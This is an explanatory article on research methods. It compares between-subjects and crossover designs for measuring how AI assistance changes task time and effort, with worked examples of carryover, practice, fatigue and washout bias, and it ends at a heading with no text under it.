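# Between-Subjects and Within-Subject Designs for Measuring How AI Assistance Changes Task Time and Effort

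## What the two designs compare

A randomised trial can measure how AI assistance changes work by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. Here the outcomes are the time a task takes and the effort it requires. In a between-subjects design, each participant works either with AI or without it, and the researcher compares the two groups. In a within-subject design, each participant works in both conditions, on different tasks, and the researcher compares each participant's results across the two conditions.

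Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI assistant shortens a coding task. In a between-subjects design, the researcher might recruit 40 developers, randomly assign 20 to work with AI and 20 to work without it, and give everyone the same task. If the AI group averages 80 minutes and the no-AI group averages 100, the estimated saving is 20 minutes. In a within-subject design, every developer would do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and the researcher would average the 40 differences in time. The tasks must differ because a developer who has just solved a problem will solve it faster the second time, with or without AI.

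Researchers currently use both designs. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) ran a between-subjects trial of Figma Make, an AI design tool sold by their employer, Figma. They gave the tool to half of 50 product designers and half of 50 product managers, and asked all 100 to make the same three design edits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) used a within-subject design. One group inspected a software requirements document with ChatGPT and another inspected it without. A week later, the groups swapped conditions and inspected a second document.

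### Two possible times, only one of them observed

For each developer, a task has two potential outcomes: the time it would take with AI and the time it would take without. The effect of AI on that developer is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, because a developer can't do the same task with and without AI at the same time. The economist John List treats this as a missing-data problem in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (2025).

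An invented example with the missing data filled in makes the point easier to see. Times are in minutes.

| Developer | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Chloe | 110 | 90 | −20 |
| Dev | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| Mean | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The average effect is the mean of the last column, −20 minutes. It also equals the difference between the means of the other two columns, so a researcher can estimate it without knowing the effect on any one person.

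A between-subjects trial on these four people would reveal only one of the two times in each row. There are six ways to choose two people for the AI arm, and the resulting differences between the arms are −75, −45, −30, −10, +5 and +35 minutes. Their average is exactly −20. Randomisation makes all six equally likely, so the difference between the group means is correct on average. A single draw can still be far off, and one of these six would make AI appear to add 35 minutes. With larger groups, the possible results cluster more closely around −20.

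Without randomisation, the error would not average out. Suppose the developers chose for themselves, and the two fastest, Ana and Ben, always chose AI. The comparison would then give −75 minutes every time. AI saved Ana and Ben only 15 of those minutes. The other 60 are the gap between the two fast developers and the two slow ones, which would exist without AI and which List calls selection bias.

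Trials usually assign permission to use AI, so the average effect they estimate is the effect of having it available. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, let developers decide whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. In the recordings of these tasks that the researchers labelled, developers sent no prompt to a model about 16% of the time, though most of them still had AI autocomplete running.

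### Two tasks in two orders

The standard within-subject design for two conditions is the crossover, also written AB/BA. It has two periods. Half the participants start with AI and half start without, and everyone then switches:

```
             Period 1               Period 2
Order AB     task 1, with AI        task 2, without AI
Order BA     task 1, without AI     task 2, with AI
```

Counterbalancing means assigning participants at random to the different orders. It corrects for period effects, which are changes from the first task to the second that are the same in both orders, such as general practice or fatigue. Suppose practice makes everyone 10 minutes faster in period 2. Developers in order AB then average 80 minutes with AI and 90 without, a difference of −10. Those in order BA average 100 minutes without AI and 70 with it, a difference of −30. The mean of the two differences is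 −20, which is the true effect of AI. If everyone had started without AI, the researcher would have reported −30 and wrongly attributed the improvement from practice to AI. A difference in difficulty between the tasks cancels out in the same way if both groups do the same task in the same period, as they did in the requirements study.

Carryover is any effect of the first condition on performance or ratings in the second. For example, a developer who has just watched an assistant lay out a program may copy that layout in the next task, when working without AI. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) models the second-period outcome as the sum of the person's baseline in that period, the effect of AI if they have it then, and any remaining effect of the first condition. Period 1 has no carryover because no condition came before it. The first period of a crossover is therefore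 a valid between-subjects experiment, which in this example compares 80 minutes with 100.

The second period fills in the missing half of each row. List illustrates this with six dealers in a sports-card market, each of whom quoted a price to a man and to a woman. Women appear to pay $1.67 more on average when only each dealer's first quote is used, but $10 more when both quotes are used, because the same six dealers are then compared across men and women. The added precision requires extra assumptions, chiefly that neither the passage of time nor the first condition distorts the second measurement.

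### Measuring time

A trial that measures clock time has to define when the clock starts and stops. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a laboratory study of ten experienced developers using a coding assistant, the clock started when the developer had read the instructions and said they were ready, and stopped when the code passed all required tests. In the Figma trial, moderators started a timer at the participant's signal and stopped it once they had checked the finished design against a reference image. The researchers could compare the timer with separate software logs. Only people who finish a task have a completion time, and across both arms just 73% finished the hardest of the three Figma tasks.

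Active time counts only the minutes a person spends on the task. The distinction between active time and clock time mattered little when developers typed alongside a chatbot, but it matters more with agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves. A developer who spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and 30 minutes answering email while it runs, has a clock time of 40 minutes and an active time of 10. A manager needs the clock time to judge whether a deadline will be met and the active time to plan the developer's week. In an analysis of its own staff's coding transcripts, METR (2026) estimated active time by adding up the 10-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agent sessions were open. Messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would count as 20 minutes. The rule is easy to apply but rather coarse,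 because a one-line message counts as ten minutes and a long silent read of the agent's output counts as none.

The easiest way to measure task time is to ask developers how long each task took. Becker and colleagues did this and checked the answers against the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, AI slowed developers by 24% according to the reported times and by 25% according to the recordings. Yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster overall. Reported times have since become harder to trust. In an update on its later experiment, METR (2026) wrote that some developers had trouble stating their time on a task because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

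### From minutes to logarithms

Task times are usually skewed to the right. No one can take less than zero minutes, but a developer who gets stuck can take three or four times the average. On the first Figma task, the mean was 11 minutes 23 seconds and the standard deviation was 8 minutes 5 seconds. A bell curve with those values would include times below zero. If a few very long times happen to fall in one arm, they can shift its average by more than AI does.

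Many researchers, Stewart and colleagues among them, therefore analyse the natural logarithm of time. Logarithms pull in the long tail. They also turn ratios into differences, which suits AI assistance if it saves a proportion of the time and not a fixed number of minutes. A cut from 100 minutes to 80 and a cut from 30 minutes to 24 are savings of 20 and 6 minutes, but on the log scale they are the same:

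ln 80 − ln 100 = 4.382 − 4.605 = −0.223 = ln 0.8

Raising *e* to the log difference and subtracting one gives the percentage change in time, so a log difference of −0.223 is a 20% cut (*e*^(−0.223) − 1 = −0.20). The percentage change is time with AI divided by time without AI, minus one, so negative values mean faster with AI. The log difference is close to the percentage change only for small effects. A 50% cut in time, for example, is −0.693 on the log scale. The 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues estimated is +0.174.

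A difference in average log time, converted to a percentage, gives the change in the geometric mean of task times. This matches the change in the ordinary mean only if AI does not change the relative spread of times. Suppose two developers without AI both take 100 minutes, while two with AI take 40 and 160. Total working time is the same, but the log analysis gives a 20% saving because the square root of 40 × 160 is 80. An assistant that solves some tasks immediately and misleads people on others could produce this pattern, so the ratio of ordinary means is a useful check. Becker and colleagues computed it and found a similar slowdown.

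### What "effort" can mean

The most common measure of effort is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Participants rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) separates the three demands, which the task imposes, from performance, effort and frustration, which arise from how the person interacts with the task. An AI tool could plausibly lower mental demand and raise frustration, and a single total would show neither change.

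The total can be weighted or unweighted. In the original, weighted version, participants also compare all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that matters more to their idea of workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. Suppose a developer gives ratings out of 100 of 70, 10, 60, 40, 60 and 30, in the order above, and weights of 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1. The weighted score is 59. The plain average of the ratings, known as Raw TLX, is 45. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 29 studies that compared the versions and found the raw score sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. Either version works if both arms use the same one. Hart also noted that workload and performance can diverge, as when someone does well on a hard task but only under heavy strain.

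Some researchers look for physical signs of mental load that do not depend on participants' opinions. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate variability while students programmed with and without AI. One brain-wave ratio and blink rate differed between conditions, which the researchers interpreted as lower mental engagement when students used AI. Skin conductance and heart rate variability did not distinguish the conditions.

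White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used reaction times instead. A small motor buzzed against the participant's shoulder or arm every few seconds, and the participant pressed a button. Slower presses suggest that the main task is taking up more attention. Twenty students reading code reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had an AI chatbot, yet their NASA-TLX ratings did not change, though a sample of 20 could easily miss a modest change. These students seem to have worked harder with AI, while Burelli's students seem to have been less engaged. The difference may come from the tasks, because a chatbot does much of the work of writing code but gives someone reading code a second thing to attend to. Since the result depends on how effort is measured, planners should choose the measure before seeing the data.

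Persistence, meaning how long people keep trying, is another separate outcome. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants fraction problems with a "skip" button and measured the share they skipped. Wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect pay, so a participant who could not solve a problem lost nothing by guessing. The researchers could therefore treat a skip as a decision to stop trying rather than a sign of low ability.

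### What chance assigns and what the researcher measures

Researchers often randomise one unit and measure another. Stewart and colleagues randomised 100 people but timed tasks, up to three per person. Someone who is quick on one task tends to be quick on the others, so the times are not independent evidence about AI. The analysis must account for this, and theirs did so by grouping each person's tasks together. Becker and colleagues randomised tasks. For nearly all of the 246 tasks supplied by 16 developers, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. Individual developers therefore worked both with and without AI, which makes the trial within-subject. It had no fixed periods and was not a crossover, in which chance assigns each person an order for working with and without AI.

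*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation based on how participants affect one another. If two teammates share code and only one has AI, the other may still work with AI output, so it is safer to assign whole teams. One person's tasks can also affect each other. A researcher who randomises tasks or runs a crossover assumes that a developer's unaided work on Tuesday is much the same whether or not they had AI on Monday.

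## How working with AI on one task changes the next

People carry things from one task to the next, such as a useful method, a gap in their knowledge, a habit of asking for help, or tiredness. In a crossover, some of these make AI's savings of time or effort look larger than they are, and others make them look smaller.

The developers in the earlier example need 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it. If those who start with AI learn little about the code and then need 110 minutes for the unaided task, their measured saving is 30 minutes instead of 20. If they instead learn a reusable method from the AI and finish the unaided task in 90 minutes, their measured saving is 10 minutes. Neither effect changes the times of developers who start without AI, so averaging the two orders reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

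| Source | What happens | Order affected | Effect on how AI looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the task type or codebase | The second task goes faster | Both | None if both orders gain equally |
| Learning to use the tool | Later AI tasks go faster than the first | Only designs with several AI tasks | Better on later tasks |
| Picking up a solution or method from the AI | The unaided task goes faster | AI first | Worse |
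| Missing the practice that unaided work would have given | The unaided task goes slower or less well | AI first | Better |
| Giving up sooner once AI is gone | People abandon unaided tasks | AI first | Better on completion, often worse on time |
| Fatigue | The second task goes slower | Both | None if equal; worse if unaided work is more tiring |
| Anticipating the next condition | People change how they do the first task | Both | Either |
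| Guessing what the experimenter wants | People try less hard without AI | Both | Usually better |

### Practice, fatigue and the tool itself

Gains from practice can be large even within one session. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic puzzle experiment with three phases, in which AI help was available only in the middle phase. Participants without AI raised their reward rate, the measure of performance, by 1.95 between the first phase and the last. In a crossover design, a gain like that would be a period effect, which cancels out if participants in both orders gain equally.

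People who work with AI on the first task may not gain as much from it as people who work without AI. Participants who could get AI help at a high cost improved by 1.66, and those who could get it at a low cost improved by 1.32, about two-thirds of the gain without AI. The evidence for a difference is weak, since even a one-sided test only just passed the lenient 10% threshold. The pattern is still a concern, with everyone learning from the first task but people who had AI learning less.

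Researchers often mention practice and carryover together. *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024), a crossover trial of a tool that suggests diagnosis codes for medical records, warns that coders may improve because they repeat the task or because they have already used the tool. Practice helps coders in both orders, while carryover from the tool helps only those who started with it.

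Fatigue works in a similar way. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a within-subject study of GitHub Copilot, participants had two hours for two programming tasks, with an optional 30-minute break in between. Tiredness that builds up at the same rate in both conditions cancels out across the two orders. But if unaided work is more tiring, the comparison makes AI look worse, because people who start without AI are more tired when they reach their AI task, and people who start with AI are fresher when they reach their unaided one.

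There is some evidence that work without AI is more tiring. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year computer science students three programming problems of rising difficulty. On the first problem, students with ChatGPT and students with ordinary web search rated their mental effort almost identically, at 2.9 on a nine-point scale. On the second and third problems, the ratings rose by over a point more in the group without AI. That group also worked longer, 24 minutes on average against 16.

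In a two-period crossover, each person does only one task with AI, so learning to use the tool can't speed up a later AI task. Such learning matters more when people do several tasks with AI, as in the trial by Becker and colleagues, who checked whether developers' results changed as they gained experience. A first encounter with an AI tool can be slow. In the trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), some developers spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute session writing questions to the assistant, and a few asked it whether it could see their code, though all had used AI coding tools before. Habits can also change quickly. Four of the developers asked one or two questions on the first task, but by the second they had the assistant write all the code.

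### Missing the practice

Shen and Tamkin ran their trial mainly to find out whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them with it. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and asked them to complete two short tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, and afterwards gave them a quiz on Trio to take without AI.

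Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the no-AI group. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the no-AI group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 35-minute limit may hide part of the time saved with AI, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

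Shen and Tamkin think the no-AI group learned more because they ran into more errors. The median was three errors per developer in that group and one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misusing Trio, and developers had to understand how the library works to fix them. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not control which errors each developer encountered.

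Bergh and Vassar found a similar loss in people with much less experience. They analysed 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming problems and the web-search group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the work without access to their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web-search group 53%. When the students answered the same questions again 48 hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot detectably faster than the other, so the gap arose during the session.

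One of the ten questions asked students to recall a line of their own code. Right after the session, 85% of the web-search group recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. This kind of memory matters more when the second task builds on the first, for example in the same codebase, than when the tasks share only a programming language.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a much larger trial in schools, with results in the same direction. Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without access, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

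### Giving up sooner

A person can also keep their skills but stop using them. Liu and colleagues tested this in three trials with 1,222 participants recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and the other solved them alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. The whole study took about 13 minutes.

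| Trial | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who could not do fractions could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. The cutoff therefore kept weaker participants in the AI group and removed them from the other. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before giving anyone AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 16 points to 6. The gap in skipping fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for worse unaided performance is therefore firmer than the evidence for less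 persistence, at least in arithmetic. In the reading trial, both differences were significant.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. After watching an assistant solve problems in seconds, people may feel that ordinary effort takes too long. They may also underestimate themselves because they don't find out what they can do alone. The trials did not test either explanation directly.

When people give up on tasks, a study can underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose developers who have just lost their AI abandon the hardest unaided tasks. Those tasks have no completion time, and leaving them out lowers the average for the unaided condition. Recording the time until the person quit also lowers the average. Counting finished tasks, by contrast, makes the AI look better.

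### When AI helps later unaided work

Other trials have found that people do better unaided after using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. Supervisors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and came back about a week later for another test and a second essay, again without AI.

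On the first test, students who had been allowed AI answered 6.7 percentage points more questions correctly than the other group, which averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each gap was 0.27 standard deviations. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, though the gain in overall quality may have been due to chance. The second essay is unusually close to the second task of a crossover, because the students answered a new question on the same topic and no longer had AI.

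Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the immediate gain, because students who had been allowed AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read several documents about a business problem and wrote an email to their boss that diagnosed it and proposed a solution, with or without an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, they all had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher.

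The follow-up was about the same business problem, so participants could do well by remembering what the AI had told them. That makes it a good test of whether people pick up a solution, but a weaker test of whether they have learned to solve the next problem. Heavy AI use was associated with good emails even when participants put in little effort, but with much better follow-up answers only when they had also worked hard on the task.

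Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect of AI on learning was positive, at 0.18 standard deviations. They also cite two experiments that tested people after a day or a week, both with estimates of 0.41. One of these appears to be an early trial with beginners learning Python. Bergh and Vassar describe that trial as finding no significant effect on retention, so its positive estimate may not be reliable. Many of the 13 experiments used AI that researchers had set up to tutor people, unlike the assistants in most trials of working speed. For programming, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on learning.

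### Why the results point both ways

How people use the AI explains part of the disagreement. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four developers who pasted in the AI's code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their second trial, where participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had AI.

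People in these trials chose how to use the AI, so the comparisons could reflect the kind of person who asks for hints rather than the effect of the hints. The same problem applies to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), a study of players of two board games. Players who explained their thinking to the assistant later did better without it, and players who asked for the next move did worse, but these were correlations.

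In a trial of 704 people practising fractions, Maier and colleagues randomly assigned some of the participants who had an AI assistant to also see regular feedback on how much they were relying on it and what that meant for their skills. The feedback cut the odds of asking the AI for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later unaided test by about half. The same AI can therefore leave people better or worse prepared for the next task, depending on what they ask it for.

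Time on the task may also affect how much people learn. Bergh and Vassar's students spent a third less time on the problems when they had ChatGPT, and so had less time to learn from them. At Middlebury, AI did not change the total learning time, but students spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Time doesn't explain every result, because Shen and Tamkin found that people learned less with AI even though it hardly reduced the time they spent.

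A trial of task time probably resembles Shen and Tamkin's conditions more than Middlebury's. Participants are usually asked to finish quickly and have no reason to learn, which encourages them to accept whatever the AI writes. Missed practice would then be the more likely carryover effect, and it would make AI look better than it is. This is a guess about how participants behave, and it would be wrong if they already knew the material well, because they would have little practice to miss.

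### Expecting AI, or expecting to lose it

In most crossovers, participants know from the start that they will work both with and without AI. Those who begin without it may put off a tedious step, hoping the assistant will handle something similar later. Those who begin with it may read its output slowly and carefully to prepare for the unaided task. These changes affect even the first period, when there is no carryover from an earlier task. Comparing the two groups in that period is therefore not quite the same as comparing people who expect to keep working with AI to people who expect to keep working without it.

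The trials of after-effects mostly avoided leading participants to expect a later unaided task. Liu and colleagues gave no warning before they removed the assistant. Contractor and Reyes did not tell students to expect more tests at the second session, and only 5% looked up anything about their topic in the meantime. Bergh and Vassar, however, announced their follow-up in advance. None of these trials varied the warning, so the size of its effect is unknown. Some of Shen and Tamkin's developers said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to the library while using the AI, which suggests that people would work differently if they expected an unaided task.

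Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. Many already have strong beliefs about AI. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much it would have raised their scores on the second test. Their average guess was 25 percentage points, about five times the measured effect. Students who had used AI guessed 4 points. A participant who expects AI to help a lot, and who works both with and without it, knows what the study compares and might try less hard without AI. Effort ratings have a further weakness because people may judge the second task against the first.

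A between-subjects design makes the comparison less obvious to participants but doesn't completely hide it. Contractor and Reyes advertised their trial as a study of learning and did not mention AI. But they still had to tell half the students not to use AI, and those students could guess that the trial was comparing people who used it with people who didn't.

### From after-effects to a crossover

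Nearly all of this evidence comes from between-subjects trials in which everyone finishes with the same unaided test. These trials compare unaided work after AI with unaided work after more unaided work. In a two-period crossover, each person works once with AI and once without, so the trials are relevant only to the order that starts with AI. None of them measured how an hour of unaided work changes the next hour with AI. The unaided hour might well help, because someone who has struggled with a problem knows better what to ask and can spot a wrong answer sooner.

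These trials also measured the effect of earlier AI use through quiz scores, recall and problems solved, but a planner needs to know how many minutes an earlier AI task adds to or takes off a later unaided one. A developer who scores 17 points lower on a quiz about Trio could take 20 minutes longer on the next Trio task or could look up the answer in one minute. Shen and Tamkin suggest using a second task in place of the quiz.

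Most of these researchers were also looking for after-effects and chose tasks that would show them. Liu and colleagues picked fractions partly because people get better at them with practice, and tested participants on more fractions seconds later. Shen and Tamkin picked a library that was new to every participant. Carryover could be far smaller than in these studies if a crossover gave experienced developers familiar tools and two unrelated tasks a week apart, but it could be as large or larger if participants worked on two features of the same unfamiliar codebase in one afternoon.

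Direct evidence from crossover experiments would settle whether working with AI on one task changes the next, but it is scarce. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 such experiments from 2015 to early 2024, all in papers that cited a guide to analysing this design. The researchers included carryover in their statistical model in only about 3% of the experiments. In most, they either ignored it or only acknowledged it as a threat to validity.

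Studies that test for learning or carryover often have too few participants to detect it. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a within-subject study of an interface for supervising several AI coding tasks at once, compares participants' ratings from the first and second sessions. None of the five differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.29 standard deviations. But with only 16 participants, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.75 standard deviations or larger. As *ParallelPilot* acknowledges, the result does not rule out learning or carryover. The comparison also pools the two orders, so a carryover effect that raised ratings in one order and lowered them in the other would cancel out.

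### Minutes, days and months

How long an effect lasts determines which designs it can harm. Tiredness goes away with rest. The reluctance to keep trying that Liu and colleagues reported might also fade quickly, but they measured it only on the problems that came right after people used the AI, so its duration is unknown. Gains and gaps in knowledge last longer. The gap between Bergh and Vassar's groups remained after 48 hours, and the gain at Middlebury remained after a week. A pause between tasks can deal with short-lived effects, but *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) notes that carryover from learning and adaptation can outlast a pause.

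Months of AI use may change what people can do without it. Maier and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, the endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths in the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop.

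A between-subjects design doesn't protect against changes like these, because they happen before the trial starts. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI when Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment, and Shen and Tamkin recruited only developers who had tried AI coding tools. Random assignment spreads this history evenly across the two arms but doesn't remove it, so the no-AI arm shows how people with AI habits work when they temporarily lose access to AI.

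Suppose a group of developers once needed 100 minutes for a task without AI and 80 with it. After two years of handing most of their code to an assistant, they still need 80 minutes with it but 115 without. A new trial would correctly find that AI now saves these developers 35 minutes, or 30%. Only 20 of those minutes are a gain over their original unaided time, because the other 15 come from lost skill. If AI had taught them better methods instead, their unaided time would have fallen and the trial would understate what they had gained.

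In a between-subjects trial that runs for months, the same changes can happen more in one arm than the other. The difference between the arms in the last month then combines AI's immediate help with its effect on people's skills since the start. That combined figure is the useful one for an employer deciding whether to buy the tool permanently. To separate the two effects, a researcher can have both arms do a task without AI at the end.

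## Whether counterbalancing, washout or a test can remove carryover

A within-subject comparison requires everything a between-subjects comparison does, such as random assignment and participants who keep to their assigned condition. It also requires three further assumptions, which List calls balanced panel, temporal stability and causal transience.

The balanced panel assumption is that everyone completes both tasks and the researcher records both results. A crossover violates it if some developers lose their AI assistant after the first task and leave rather than do the second. List suggests holding back most of the payment until the end, which should keep people from dropping out by choice but won't help those who can't finish the task.

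Temporal stability means that the result does not depend on when the researcher measures it, so the same developer in the same condition would take as long on the second task as on the first. Practice, fatigue and a harder second task all violate it.

Causal transience means that each condition affects only its own task. The first condition has no lasting effect, and knowing what comes next doesn't change how people work. List considers this the hardest of the three to satisfy. He illustrates it with an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy, who asked people to judge a car seller's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who read only the $250 version, 36% called that lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both versions, apparently because it looked milder next to the $1,000 lie. List's sports-card dealers could not make such comparisons because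 they didn't know they were in an experiment, but participants in an AI trial always know whether they have an assistant.

### How unequal carryover biases the result

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, work out what the second period of a crossover measures. They define carryover by comparison with someone who joins the study at the second task and has done nothing before it. It follows from their definitions that:

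difference in period 2 = true effect of AI + carryover into the AI task − carryover into the unaided task

In period 2, people doing the AI task have just worked without AI, and people doing the unaided task have just worked with it. The two carryovers cancel only if they are equal on average, though neither has to be zero. Unequal carryover is called differential carryover.

Suppose developers need 100 minutes for a task without AI and 80 with it. If they do the first task without AI, the practice saves them 10 minutes on the second. If they do the first task with AI, they practise less and save only 4 minutes.

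| | Period 1 | Period 2 | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order AB (AI first) | 80, with AI | 96, without AI | −16 |
| Order BA (AI second) | 100, without AI | 70, with AI | −30 |
| With AI minus without | −20 | −26 | −23 |

The first period gives the true effect, −20 minutes. In the second period, the AI task takes 80 − 10 = 70 minutes and the unaided task takes 100 − 4 = 96, a difference of −26. The formula gives the same answer: −20 + (−10) − (−4) = −26. Averaging the two periods gives −23, so the trial overstates the saving by 3 minutes, half of the 6-minute differential carryover. Liu and Zhang prove that the error is always half when the researcher gives the two periods equal weight.

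Recruiting more people does not reduce this error. It narrows the confidence interval around −23, and with enough people the interval would exclude the true value of −20.

The error can also go the other way. If developers who start with AI pick up a method that saves them 20 minutes on the unaided task, the second period compares 70 minutes with 80, and the average effect shrinks to −15. A helpful tool would look harmful only if the differential carryover were more than twice the true effect. Ho and Min describe an invented opioid painkiller for which this happens, because patients who switch from the drug to a placebo suffer withdrawal so severe that the drug appears to cause pain in the trial.

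### What counterbalancing removes

Counterbalancing relaxes the assumption of temporal stability by allowing times to change between the first task and the second, as long as they change equally with and without AI. In the example, it removes the 4 minutes that both orders gain from practice but not the other 6, which only one order gains.

Random assignment to an order makes the two groups similar at the start of period 1. By period 2, one group has had AI and the other has not. Participants are not randomized again, and their first condition determines their second, so a comparison of the groups in period 2 mixes the effect of AI with any difference the first condition created.

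Whether two changes are equal also depends on the scale. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it in the first period, and practice saves 10 minutes in both orders. The practice effect cancels exactly in minutes but not in log times, because 10 minutes is a larger share of 80 than of 100. With second-period times of 90 and 70 minutes, a researcher who analyses log times would report a 21% saving instead of 20%. If practice instead took 10% off every task, it would cancel on the log scale but not in minutes. The error is small here, but it grows with the amount of practice, so a planner should think about whether practice is more likely to save a fixed number of minutes or a fixed share.

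### What a washout removes

Washout periods come from drug trials, where researchers can base their length on how quickly the body clears the drug. List points out that behavioural experiments have no comparable measure. Three hours might be enough for a developer to recover from tiredness, but no one knows how long it takes to lose the habit of asking the assistant first.

Knowledge is even harder to wash out. Frattini and colleagues note that a washout is often not feasible in software engineering because participants would have to unlearn a technique or tool. One of the learning differences described earlier lasted at least a week, so a week-long washout may not be enough.

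A washout can even increase the error if two kinds of carryover were cancelling each other. Suppose working unaided is more tiring, so developers in order BA take 6 minutes longer on their second task because of fatigue. If everyone does both tasks in one afternoon, the second-period times are 76 minutes with AI and 96 without, a difference of −20, which happens to be correct. A week's rest removes the fatigue but doesn't make up for the missed practice, so the times become 70 minutes with AI and 96 without, a difference of −26.

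Long gaps also leave time for other things to change. List discusses a study by Matthias Rodemeier, who measured how much customers of a delivery service would pay to offset carbon emissions. Their purchases implied about €16 per tonne. In a survey 10 to 11 months later, the average answer was €200. The long gap made it unlikely that the purchases had influenced the answers, but customers may have changed their minds about the climate by then. The survey also involved no real money. Rodemeier couldn't match the survey answers to individual purchases, so he couldn't tell how dropout had affected the comparison. An AI trial with a gap of months would face similar problems, and the assistant's developer might release a new version between the two periods.

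List suggests choosing the length of the gap with a pilot study that tries several lengths and checks whether the two orders give similar results. This is sensible in principle, but a pilot is small, and even a full trial usually has too few people to detect a difference between the orders.

### Testing for carryover

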